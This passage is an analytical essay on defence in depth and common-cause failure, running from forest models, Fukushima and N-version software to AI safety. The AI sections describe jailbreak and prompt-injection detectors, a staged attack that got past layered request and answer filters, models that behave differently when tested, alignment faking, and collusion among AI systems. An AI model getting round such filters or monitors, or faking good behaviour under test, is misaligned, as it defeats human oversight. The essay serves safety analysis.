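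Dividing the forest between owners spreads firebreaks more evenly. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) split a grid of 128 by 128 sites into equal plots, with between one and 16,384 owners. Each owner planted to get the best return from their own plot. Owners could not count on their neighbours to stop fires, so they built firebreaks on their own land even where sparks were rare. With 16 owners, firebreaks were already spread almost evenly over the forest.

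Vorobeychik and colleagues then ran the test missing from the work on risk aversion, keeping the trees where they were and moving the centre of the spark map to random places. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners were much less fragile than the forest with a single planner. Across many settings, forests with fewer than 256 owners also stayed close to the best possible return under the original map. A single planner would have considered many of their firebreaks wasteful, but they gave protection when the map changed.

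Divided ownership also had drawbacks. The largest fires were larger when there were more owners, even under the original map. With 4,096 owners, each plot had only four sites, too few to make a firebreak worthwhile unless the fire risk was very high. With that many owners and free planting, the forest as a whole returned almost nothing.

### Image classifiers trained against one kind of attack

Researchers have measured a similar effect in image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An attacker can alter a picture of a dog so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still sees a dog. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures and train the classifier to label them correctly. The kinds of alteration they choose to generate set the threat model.

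Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, studied defences for image classifiers. The most popular defence at the time was to train against attacks that could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. They trained 48 classifiers using eight kinds of attack, then tested them on six attacks not used in their training, including warping the picture and adding simulated fog or snow. On the paper's scale, a score of 100 means that a classifier did as well as the best classifiers trained against that attack.

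| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against one attack tripled the classifier's score on unseen attacks. Increasing the pixel change from 8 to 16 then raised the score on the expected attack by 6.5 points but lowered it on the others by 4.7. A developer who tested only against the expected attack would have seen an improvement. Even the most heavily trained classifier did better against unseen attacks than one with no adversarial training.

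Adding a second attack to the training hardly helped. The best classifier trained against a single attack averaged 50.7 on the unseen attacks, using an attack that limits the total change to the picture. Training against the pixel attack as well took twice as much computing and raised the average to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tested a method that mixes random, harmless alterations into the training pictures without using any attack. It raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2, which was well below adversarial training, but it also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

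*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) formally defines the problem. It treats a threat model as the set of altered versions of each picture that an attacker could make. An unforeseen attacker can make every version the developer assumed, plus others. The classifier's expected loss, a measure of its errors, cannot be lower for this larger set, so the question is how much higher it will be.

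Dai and colleagues prove a limit on this increase. The limit depends on variation, their term for how much the classifier's internal description of a picture can change across all the alterations the attacker can really make. Developers cannot measure this because they do not know which alterations those are, but they can measure variation across the alterations they assumed and train the classifier to keep it small. This helps only if small variation across the assumed alterations implies small variation across the real ones. The researchers prove such a link for some simple linear models but say it is unclear whether one exists for neural networks. If the developers assumed no attack at all, the measured variation is always zero and gives no information about other attacks.

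Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They trained a classifier against one attack, and it correctly labelled 88 per cent of unaltered pictures and 67 per cent of pictures under that attack. Its accuracy then depended heavily on what they added to the attacker's options:

- Allowing the same attack at double strength cut accuracy to 35 per cent.
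- Allowing small shifts in the positions of pixels cut it to under 1 per cent.
- Allowing changes of colour made almost no difference.

When the attacker could choose whichever of several attacks worked best on each picture, the classifier's accuracy was 0.33 per cent. Training it to keep variation small raised this to 11.77 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88 to 85 per cent. In another experiment, which used a different attack in training, the method raised accuracy from 2.48 to 12.59 per cent but lowered it by ten percentage points on unaltered pictures.

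### Newer results on unseen attacks

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Some involve detectors that screen the prompts people send to a language model. They look for jailbreaks, which try to get round the model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, built such detectors from 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. The usual test draws its prompts from the same collections used for training. Fomin instead left one whole collection out of training at a time and tested the detector on it. For one language model, the chance that the detector would rank a malicious prompt above a harmless one fell from 99.6 per cent in the usual test to 91.2 per cent. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

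The detectors had partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. For example, a detector can do well by learning that prompts formatted like one collection are malicious and those formatted like another are harmless. Fomin tried several standard remedies, and none closed the gap. This problem differs from the forest planter's because nobody chose to rely on formatting. The detectors came to depend on it during training, and the usual test could not reveal this.

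Other detectors have done well on attacks that were not in their training data. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one for models that accept pictures as well as text. Its developers trained it on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. It averaged 97 to 98 per cent on six kinds of jailbreak, by the measure that Fomin used. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) presents a detector for altered pictures. After training on two kinds of attack, it was 93.5 to 97.5 per cent accurate on four others. Rival detectors in the same test ranged from 45 per cent, no better than guessing, to 94.5 per cent.

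Progress seems slower for classifiers that must label an altered picture correctly, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong with it. *Generalist++* (2025) reports a training method that beats earlier ones on distortions absent from training, such as blurring and changes in brightness. But *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to withstand a range of attacks and finds that gains remain limited and some of the more promising approaches need too much computing to be practical.

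One likely reason for the mixed results is that a defence works against a new threat only if the threat has the feature the defence relies on. The successful detector had learned to recognise harmful requests, which all six kinds of jailbreak contained. A detector that relies on formatting will fail when the formatting changes. Even good results on unseen attacks may not last once attackers can study the defence. Nasr and colleagues, whose 2025 work Fomin cites, got past twelve recent defences with attacks that adapted to them.

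### How far this applies to institutions

Carlson and Doyle say their forest model does not realistically represent any specific system and has at best a remote connection with forest management. They still think the pattern is very general, and argue in *Complexity and robustness* (2002) that intricate internal structure and a mixture of robustness and fragility inevitably go together in complex systems and are not accidents of evolution or engineering.

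The model is supported partly by its predictions of how often disasters of each size occur, but this is weak evidence about institutions. Manning, Carlson and Doyle found in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that one version of the model agrees well with records of wildfires and power cuts. However, the version behind the patch-size formula predicts too few large fires and breaks down when firebreaks are sparse. The hundredfold difference in patch size therefore illustrates the mechanism but should not be used as an estimate for real forests, let alone hospitals or banks. Other mechanisms can produce similar patterns of disaster sizes, so a good match would not show that tuning was the cause.

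The basic argument applies beyond trees, wherever people allocate a fixed budget according to expected loss and protection against one hazard does little against another. A hospital that stores vaccine for one disease is in roughly this position, because the vaccine will probably be useless against a different disease. Spending on nurses is different, since nurses can treat patients with either disease.

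Real institutions have some advantages over the model forest. Unlike a firebreak, their staff and equipment can move to wherever trouble starts. Institutions can also revise their estimates of where trouble is likely after a surprise, provided they survive it. Few optimise as thoroughly as the simulated planter, and many share their work with other organisations that plan separately. Vorobeychik and colleagues found that dividing a model forest among separate planners made it less fragile.

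But learning from experience can also tune a system more closely to the hazards it expects. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies the same model to the ageing immune system. Over a lifetime, the body replaces general-purpose immune cells with memory cells specific to past infections. In the model, this makes the body better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones. An institution that changes its procedures only in response to its own past incidents might specialise in the same way. Competition could push it further, as it did with the hares, if rivals that spend less on rare hazards look more efficient in most years.

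The image experiments provide measurements, but they resemble institutions even less. A classifier cannot notice that a picture looks strange and ask for help, as a nurse or a plant operator can. The results may not fully carry over even to ordinary photographs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that, for models trained from scratch, resistance to artificial distortions is only weakly related to resistance to natural changes in pictures.

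Institutions can borrow the method used in these experiments. Kang and colleagues discovered the drawback of heavy tuning only because they kept six attacks out of training and tested on them separately. An emergency service could similarly hold occasional drills for events outside its plans. If its results in those drills get worse while those in planned drills improve, its preparations are probably becoming too specialised.

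## Backup safeguards that fail together

Like the tuned forests, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had strong protection against one hazard, earthquakes, and much weaker protection against another, flooding. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shook most of its reactor buildings much harder than the designers had assumed, but in its 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had impaired the main safety features. A tsunami arrived within the hour and disabled most of the plant's backup systems in minutes.

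When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures remove much of the benefit of defence in depth, because a backup adds safety only if it still works when the first safeguard has failed.

### The tsunami that Fukushima's designers assumed

The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami 3.1 metres above sea level, the height measured at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. There were no records of large tsunamis starting directly offshore, and the designers took this as support for the low figure. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea.

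Later estimates were higher. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method that relied on historical records and assumed that no tsunami would start in the ocean trench off Fukushima. In 2009 TEPCO, which ran the plant, used newer data on tides and the sea floor to estimate a tsunami height of 6.1 metres, and raised some pump motors as a result. Between 2007 and 2009 it also ran a trial calculation that assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in that part of the trench. This produced a tsunami of around 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings.

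TEPCO asked the engineering society to review the assumptions behind such calculations, and the review was still under way in March 2011. Meanwhile, TEPCO added no temporary protection, and the regulator did not demand any. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power.

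The magnitude 9.0 earthquake was larger than Japanese scientists had thought credible in that area. This does not fully excuse leaving such a high tsunami out of the plant's threat model, because TEPCO's own staff had calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake could cause one about as high, at 15 metres.

### How one flood disabled so many backups

The plant worked as designed at first. When the earthquake struck at 14:46, the three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling, which depended on electricity. The earthquake had cut the external power lines, so emergency diesel generators started in all six units.

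The first wave came about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second wave, about ten minutes after that, reached 14 to 15 metres. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power.

| Backup | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Water-cooled generators | The wave wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled them, and water also entered the buildings |
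| Air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 | The generators seemed unharmed, but water ruined their switchgear in a basement |
| Batteries in Units 1, 2 and 4 | Water reached the batteries, panels or connections, and power faded within 15 minutes |
| Cables for borrowing power from another unit | They linked the units only in pairs, and neither unit in the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 had a working generator |
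| Emergency procedures | They assumed that staff could read the instruments, which had lost power in Units 1 and 2 |

The air-cooled generators did not need seawater, so they could replace the others if the pumps failed. But like much of the plant, they depended on electrical equipment in a basement, so they were useless in a flood. The blackout plan had a similar gap. It allowed for eight hours without the main power supply, assuming the batteries would last that long.

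Operators had just closed a valve on Unit 1's emergency cooling system, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. When the power failed, they could not tell whether the system's valves were open, and later attempts to restart it failed. TEPCO estimates that core damage began at about 18:50 that day. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept Unit 3 cool until early on 13 March and Unit 2 until 14 March, after which those cores melted too.

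The failures also spread from one unit to another. On 14 March a hydrogen explosion in Unit 3 damaged the hoses and fire engines that crews were using to cool the reactors. It also disabled the route they had prepared for releasing pressure from Unit 2.

The one generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground. It powered Unit 6, and staff later used it to power Unit 5 as well. Both units shut down safely.

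The National Diet of Japan's commission was not convinced that the flood caused all of this. TEPCO had timed the waves at a gauge 1.5 km offshore, and the commission argued that one generator in Unit 1 might have stopped before the water reached it. TEPCO later replied that the power sources failed within a short time of each other, that no aftershock occurred then, and that photographs and plant data match the arrival of the water. The flood is the better explanation for the loss of the generators. The commission also suspected that the earthquake caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, which is harder to rule out without inspecting the pipes. Whatever stopped the generators, the commission was right that the power supply lacked "redundancy, diversity and independence". For example, all the outside lines came from two substations, and the earthquake disabled both.

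### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa plant, further north, was the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre, and a tsunami of about 13 metres hit it. All three of its reactors shut down safely. Its designers had started with almost the same tsunami estimate as Fukushima's designers.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of the highest tsunami | 3.1 m | About 3 m |
| Ground level at the main buildings | About 10 m (Units 1 to 4) | 14.8 m |
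| Later estimate by the standard method | 6.1 m (2009) | 13.6 m (2002) |
| Tsunami in March 2011 | 14–15 m | About 13 m |

Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, explain the difference. Their employer, Tohoku Electric, already favoured a site level of around 15 metres when it set up a committee in 1968, including nine outside experts, to advise on tsunamis. The experts warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might produce a higher tsunami than the better-known ones of 1896 and 1933. They advised building on high ground and thought 15 metres would be enough. This is the company's own account, but the height of the site is not in doubt.

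The plant still had little margin. The earthquake lowered the land by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the wave. Water came in through a seawater channel, flooded part of Unit 2's basement and disabled part of a cooling system. Two of the unit's three emergency generators lost their cooling and became unavailable, though every unit still had at least one that could run. *Failure of the reactor component cooling water system and others by tsunami*, a record held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, rates this as level 2 on the international scale of nuclear events, on which Fukushima was level 7. Four of the five outside power lines also failed, according to Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues*, which attributes the plant's survival partly to luck. Tohoku Electric has since worked on a seawall about 29 metres above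 sea level, according to the Japanese industry body JAIF.

Onagawa's high ground kept the tsunami away from the main buildings, so most of the backups in all three units survived. At Fukushima, a fourteenth generator in the same basement would have flooded with the others, but one on dry ground might have saved a reactor. This is partly why many plants later bought portable pumps and generators.

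### The arithmetic of joint failure

If two safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time, both will fail at once in 1 of every 10,000 cases, provided their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* why safeguards built in the same way usually do not fail independently.

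Let *q* be the chance that such a safeguard fails in a particular situation. It may be nearly zero on an ordinary day and close to 1 in a flood. If two of these safeguards face the same situation and fail by separate strokes of bad luck, the chance that both fail is *q* × *q*, or *q*². Their overall chance of failing together is the average of *q*² over all the situations that might arise. The variance of *q*, which measures how much it differs between situations, is by definition the average of *q*² minus the square of the average of *q*. Rearranging gives:

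chance that both fail = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

The first term is the rate of joint failure given by simple multiplication. The second is never negative, so two safeguards of this kind fail together at least that often. They fail together at exactly that rate only if every situation is equally difficult.

Suppose two safeguards always fail in the 1 per cent of situations nobody foresaw and never fail otherwise. The average of *q*, the probability that a safeguard fails in a given situation, is then 0.01, and its variance is 0.0099. The probability that both fail is the square of the average plus the variance, or 0.0001 + 0.0099 = 0.01. One safeguard alone would fail just as often, so the backup adds no protection, and neither would further backups that fail in the same situations.

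In a less extreme case, each safeguard might fail half the time in the unforeseen situations and 0.5 per cent of the time in the rest. Each would then fail about 1 per cent of the time overall, but the two would still fail together about once in 400. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would only halve the rate at which they all fail together, whereas adding an independent one would divide it by 100.

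Testing may not reveal a shared weakness. In the first example, a developer who tests both safeguards only in foreseen situations will see no failures. The formula also slightly understates the risk, because it assumes that one failure does not cause another. At Fukushima, the explosion in Unit 3 did cause another failure.

### Making the backups different

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the result to safeguards built by two different methods, A and B:

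chance that both fail = (average of *q*<sub>A</sub>) × (average of *q*<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same situations. It is negative if each is strong where the other is weak, so the pair fails together less often than two independent safeguards would. The table shows some possible backups for a safeguard that always fails in 1 per cent of situations and never in the rest.

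| Situations in which the backup fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| The same 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 1%, half of them shared with the first safeguard | 1 in 200 |
| 1%, unrelated to the first safeguard's | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1%, none of them shared | 0 |
| 5%, unrelated to the first safeguard's | 1 in 2,000 |

The backup in the last row fails five times as often as the original. If its failures are unrelated to the original's, the two are still 20 times less likely to fail together than the original and an exact copy. A buyer who compares only individual failure rates would choose the copy.

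A general argument also favors mixing methods. The square of *q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub> cannot be negative, so *q*<sub>A</sub> × *q*<sub>B</sub> is never more than the average of *q*<sub>A</sub>² and *q*<sub>B</sub>². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. How much less often depends on whether the methods differ in a way that matters for the threat. Fukushima had both air-cooled and water-cooled generators, which helps when a pump breaks, but the locations of their switchgear did not differ enough.

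### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make their errors independent. If one version has a bug, the others should outvote it, unless they make the same mistake.

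Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

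The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this second kind of joint failure, which occurs because some inputs are harder than others.

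A backup still prevented most failures. On average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million cases, and two versions chosen at random both failed on about 13. The second version therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 1,400.

Supporters of N-version programming, including its pioneer Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the experiment used inexperienced students and a less rigorous development process than the method requires. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson said that critics had misdescribed their work. They said they had never claimed that the method was useless, only that nobody should calculate its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently.

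The critics reasonably questioned how far the exact numbers apply to professional software. They were less persuasive on whether the versions fail independently, because a better process makes every version more reliable without necessarily making the remaining failures independent. In a later NASA project, 60 programmers at four universities wrote and checked 20 versions of an aerospace program, and the failures were again not independent.

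### Training methods for AI that share weaknesses

AI developers who rely on several safeguards face the same problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. In the second case, they would fail ten times as often as a single technique with a 1 per cent failure rate.

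To see where AI safety might lie between these extremes, they compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the highly rated ones.
- **AI feedback:** another AI model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
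- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with traits such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined results.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

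They then asked which techniques would be at risk under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Techniques not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations | 6 | Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | Representation engineering, amplification (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 | Debate, amplification, Scientist AI |
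| Training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 | Representation engineering, amplification, Scientist AI |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | Representation engineering, amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | Human feedback, representation engineering, amplification (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or weaker performance | 2 | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering (debate unclear) |

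Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest safeguards to adopt, and their weaknesses overlap the most. All three are at risk under the same five conditions, largely because they depend on the standard way of training today's models. Adding one of them to another may therefore provide little extra protection under those conditions.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from these three, but developers are also least likely to pay for them. Dung and Mai are less confident about both methods than the table suggests. In their discussion, they say that amplification could be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and that a sufficiently capable Scientist AI might cause harm even without goals, for instance by manipulating people.

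They think combining debate with representation engineering is more promising in the near term, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. The exception is the condition in the first row of the table, where a system behaves well in training and badly in unfamiliar situations. This exception is important here because such a system fails when its designers' assumptions no longer hold. It was also unclear, when they wrote, whether debate could work as part of training a leading model.

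This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They chose the techniques and conditions themselves and judged each combination by argument. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula cannot be calculated from the table, because two techniques may both be at risk from deception even though one would nearly always survive it, and nobody knows how likely any of the conditions are. Dung and Mai also left out tests, monitoring and rules, which may fail for different reasons from training methods and so make better backups.

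### Measured overlap between AI systems

A related question is how often different AI models make the same mistakes. This matters for oversight because developers increasingly use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

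Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A monitor bought from a competitor may therefore be less independent than it seems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

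Wrong answers to exam questions are only a rough guide to failures of oversight, because a monitor's job is often easier than the task it is checking, and the monitor can have information that the other model lacks. A more direct worry is that several safeguards may depend on the same fact about the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, models that behave differently when they recognise a test are a growing problem. Ten different tests of such a model may all give the same false reassurance. Similarly, every monitor that reads a model's visible reasoning will become less useful if that reasoning stops being informative.

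Joint failure is more likely still when an adversary is looking for it. *STACK* (McKenzie et al., 2025) studied a language model protected by one filter on requests and another on answers. On a set of especially dangerous requests, existing attacks never got a harmful answer past the best version of this setup, but an attack designed to defeat the layers in combination succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Multiplying the filters' failure rates against the older attacks would have given an estimated joint failure rate of zero.

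## Safeguards that cause harm themselves

Some safeguards leave people worse off than before. A measure against one threat can make another more damaging, an attacker can take control of a protective system, and a fault in a widely used safeguard can affect everything it protects. These failures differ from that of a backup that fails along with the first safeguard, which wastes money but usually does no other harm.

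### Aircraft parked together in Hawaii

General Walter Short, the US Army commander in Hawaii, had grouped his aircraft close together on the airfields of Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, so that his men could guard them against sabotage. The aircraft were still grouped this way when Japanese planes attacked on the morning of 7 December 1941. Navy Secretary Frank Knox visited within days and concluded in his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President* (U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack) that bunching the aircraft had made the attack more effective.

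Parking aircraft close together makes them easier to guard against saboteurs but more vulnerable to bombs. Suppose 64 aircraft each take up a square plot. If they are scattered, guards have to watch all four sides of every plot, or 256 sides. If they are parked in a block of eight by eight, only 32 sides face outwards, so the same guards can watch each side eight times as closely. But a bomb that would have hit one scattered aircraft can hit several in the block, and fire can spread between them.

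The army in Hawaii had three levels of alert, according to the report of the Roberts Commission, a presidential inquiry (U.S. Senate, 1942). Alert No. 1 covered sabotage and uprisings, "with no threat from without". Alert No. 2 added defence against aircraft, ships and submarines, and No. 3 put every unit in its field position. On 27 November Washington warned Short that Japan might attack at any moment. Within an hour Short ordered Alert No. 1, which was still in force ten days later. The definitions make No. 1 look like a milder form of No. 2, and nothing in them indicates that precautions against saboteurs might help bombers.

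Short knew that an air raid was possible, because early in 1941 he had received a copy of a letter from Knox that ranked attack by bombers and torpedo planes above sabotage. *Critical Period*, a chapter of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's later report, records why he still prepared against sabotage. He thought the War Department expected nothing worse, and a higher alert would have interrupted the training of crews who were ferrying aircraft to the Philippines. He also told Washington that he had alerted his command against sabotage, and nobody objected. In October, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, had objected to a related plan to use air force staff as guards, because it fitted badly with the effort to build up air strength in Hawaii.

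It is hard to say how many aircraft the army lost because it had bunched them together. The navy worried less about sabotage but had not dispersed its aircraft either, and both services lost most of their planes on the ground in the first attack. Low readiness probably mattered at least as much. A later official review, the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995), noted that Short's fighters needed four hours' notice and that the ammunition for his anti-aircraft guns was some distance from the guns. Short had feared sabotage largely because of the number of people of Japanese origin living in Hawaii, but none occurred. The Star-Advertiser's *U.S. aircraft and fighters were sitting ducks* cites three historians who found no case of Japanese sabotage during his command.

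Suppose parking aircraft close together would save 5 if saboteurs came but lose an extra 50 if bombers came. It would then be worthwhile only if sabotage were more than ten times as likely as an air raid. Short and the other senior officers put the chance of a raid at practically nil, so bunching the aircraft was reasonable on their own estimate, but that estimate was wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 1946 a joint committee of Congress attributed the failures in Hawaii to errors of judgment, not dereliction of duty.

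### A cockpit door that kept the captain out

Airlines had long trained crews to cooperate with hijackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators wanted to keep hijackers out of the cockpit. From November 2003, international rules required larger passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist forced entry, small-arms fire and grenade fragments. On many aircraft, cabin crew can open the door with an emergency code if the pilots fall ill. A hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside can override it and keep the door locked.

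On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit for a break. The co-pilot then set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain asked to be let in and called on the intercom. The cockpit recorder picked up what sounded like violent blows on the door, but the door held. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The 2016 report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs these events and concludes that the co-pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately.

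The cockpit door worked as specified. Its designers had to decide whether the person inside or outside the cockpit should have the final say over entry, and they chose the person inside. This keeps out an attacker in the cabin, but it also lets a pilot who is the attacker keep everyone else out, because the lock works the same way in both cases. A similar case had occurred in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone in the cockpit, crashed it in Namibia and killed 33 people.

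Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. American airlines already did this by sending in a flight attendant when a pilot left. Many European airlines adopted the practice, but it meant opening the door more often and giving more people access to the cockpit. In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. The Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017.

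The BEA concentrated on pilots' mental health rather than asking for a different cockpit door, because a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot shortly before the crash and the airline never heard about it. The BEA called for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and for help for pilots who hide an illness because they fear losing their income. European rules adopted in 2018 require a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for an airline. They also require access to a support programme. These measures aim to reduce the risk of a dangerous pilot without making the cockpit easier for hijackers to enter, but they depend on pilots being willing to come forward.

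### An attack on a plant's safety controllers

Many chemical plants have one set of controllers to run the process and a separate set of safety controllers to shut it down if, say, the pressure rises too far. In 2017 attackers used malicious software now known as Triton to break into the safety controllers at a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 American prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack. The prosecutors allege that the attackers meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby.

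The controllers' designers had planned for accidental faults. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted on what to do, so one broken processor could not disable the protection. Voting helps much less against someone who can change the program, because all three processors may then run the altered version and agree.

The usual reliability figures also assume that failures are accidental. Engineers rated this type of controller as suitable for uses where a safety system must fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, such a system should fail to prevent an accident less than once in 10,000 years. That holds only if the pressure rise and the failure are independent, and an intruder who controls both the safety system and the system that regulates the pressure can cause them at the same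 time.

The attackers' software at the Saudi plant accidentally caused a fault, and the controllers automatically shut the plant down twice. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that one shutdown followed a failed check that the processors were running matching programs. A feature intended for accidental faults had therefore exposed a deliberate attack, though more careful attackers might have avoided triggering it. It also mattered that the controllers responded to an internal fault by stopping the plant rather than letting it run unprotected.

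A safety controller is a tempting target because an attacker who disables it removes the last automatic protection, and one who triggers it needlessly can halt production. Network connections make controllers easier to attack, although they also let engineers check and update equipment without visiting every cabinet. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advises customers to isolate safety controllers from other networks and to keep them physically locked against reprogramming except when changing the program. The main international standard for such systems began requiring a security risk assessment in 2016, the year before the attack.

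### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. It runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early in the boot process, which makes it hard for malicious programs to hide from it or switch it off. But a fault in the software can crash the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new attack patterns for its software to detect. According to the company's analysis, published the following month, the file made the software check the 21st item in a list that had only 20. Earlier files had never used the 21st item, so testing had not revealed the mismatch. When the software tried to read past the end of the list, Windows crashed.

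CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected computers crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the fix. Staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses the outage as an example of severe harm from a single accepted change, and cites 8.5 million crashed systems and losses of at least $2 billion in the UK. By Microsoft's count, the crashed systems were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers.

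An average failure rate would not have shown that so many computers could fail at once. Suppose each of 8.5 million computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing in a given year. If the crashes are independent, about 8,500 computers crash each year, or 23 a day, and repair staff can easily cope. A shared fault that crashes every machine once in 1,000 years, on average, gives the same failure rate, but all 8.5 million computers then need repair on the same morning.

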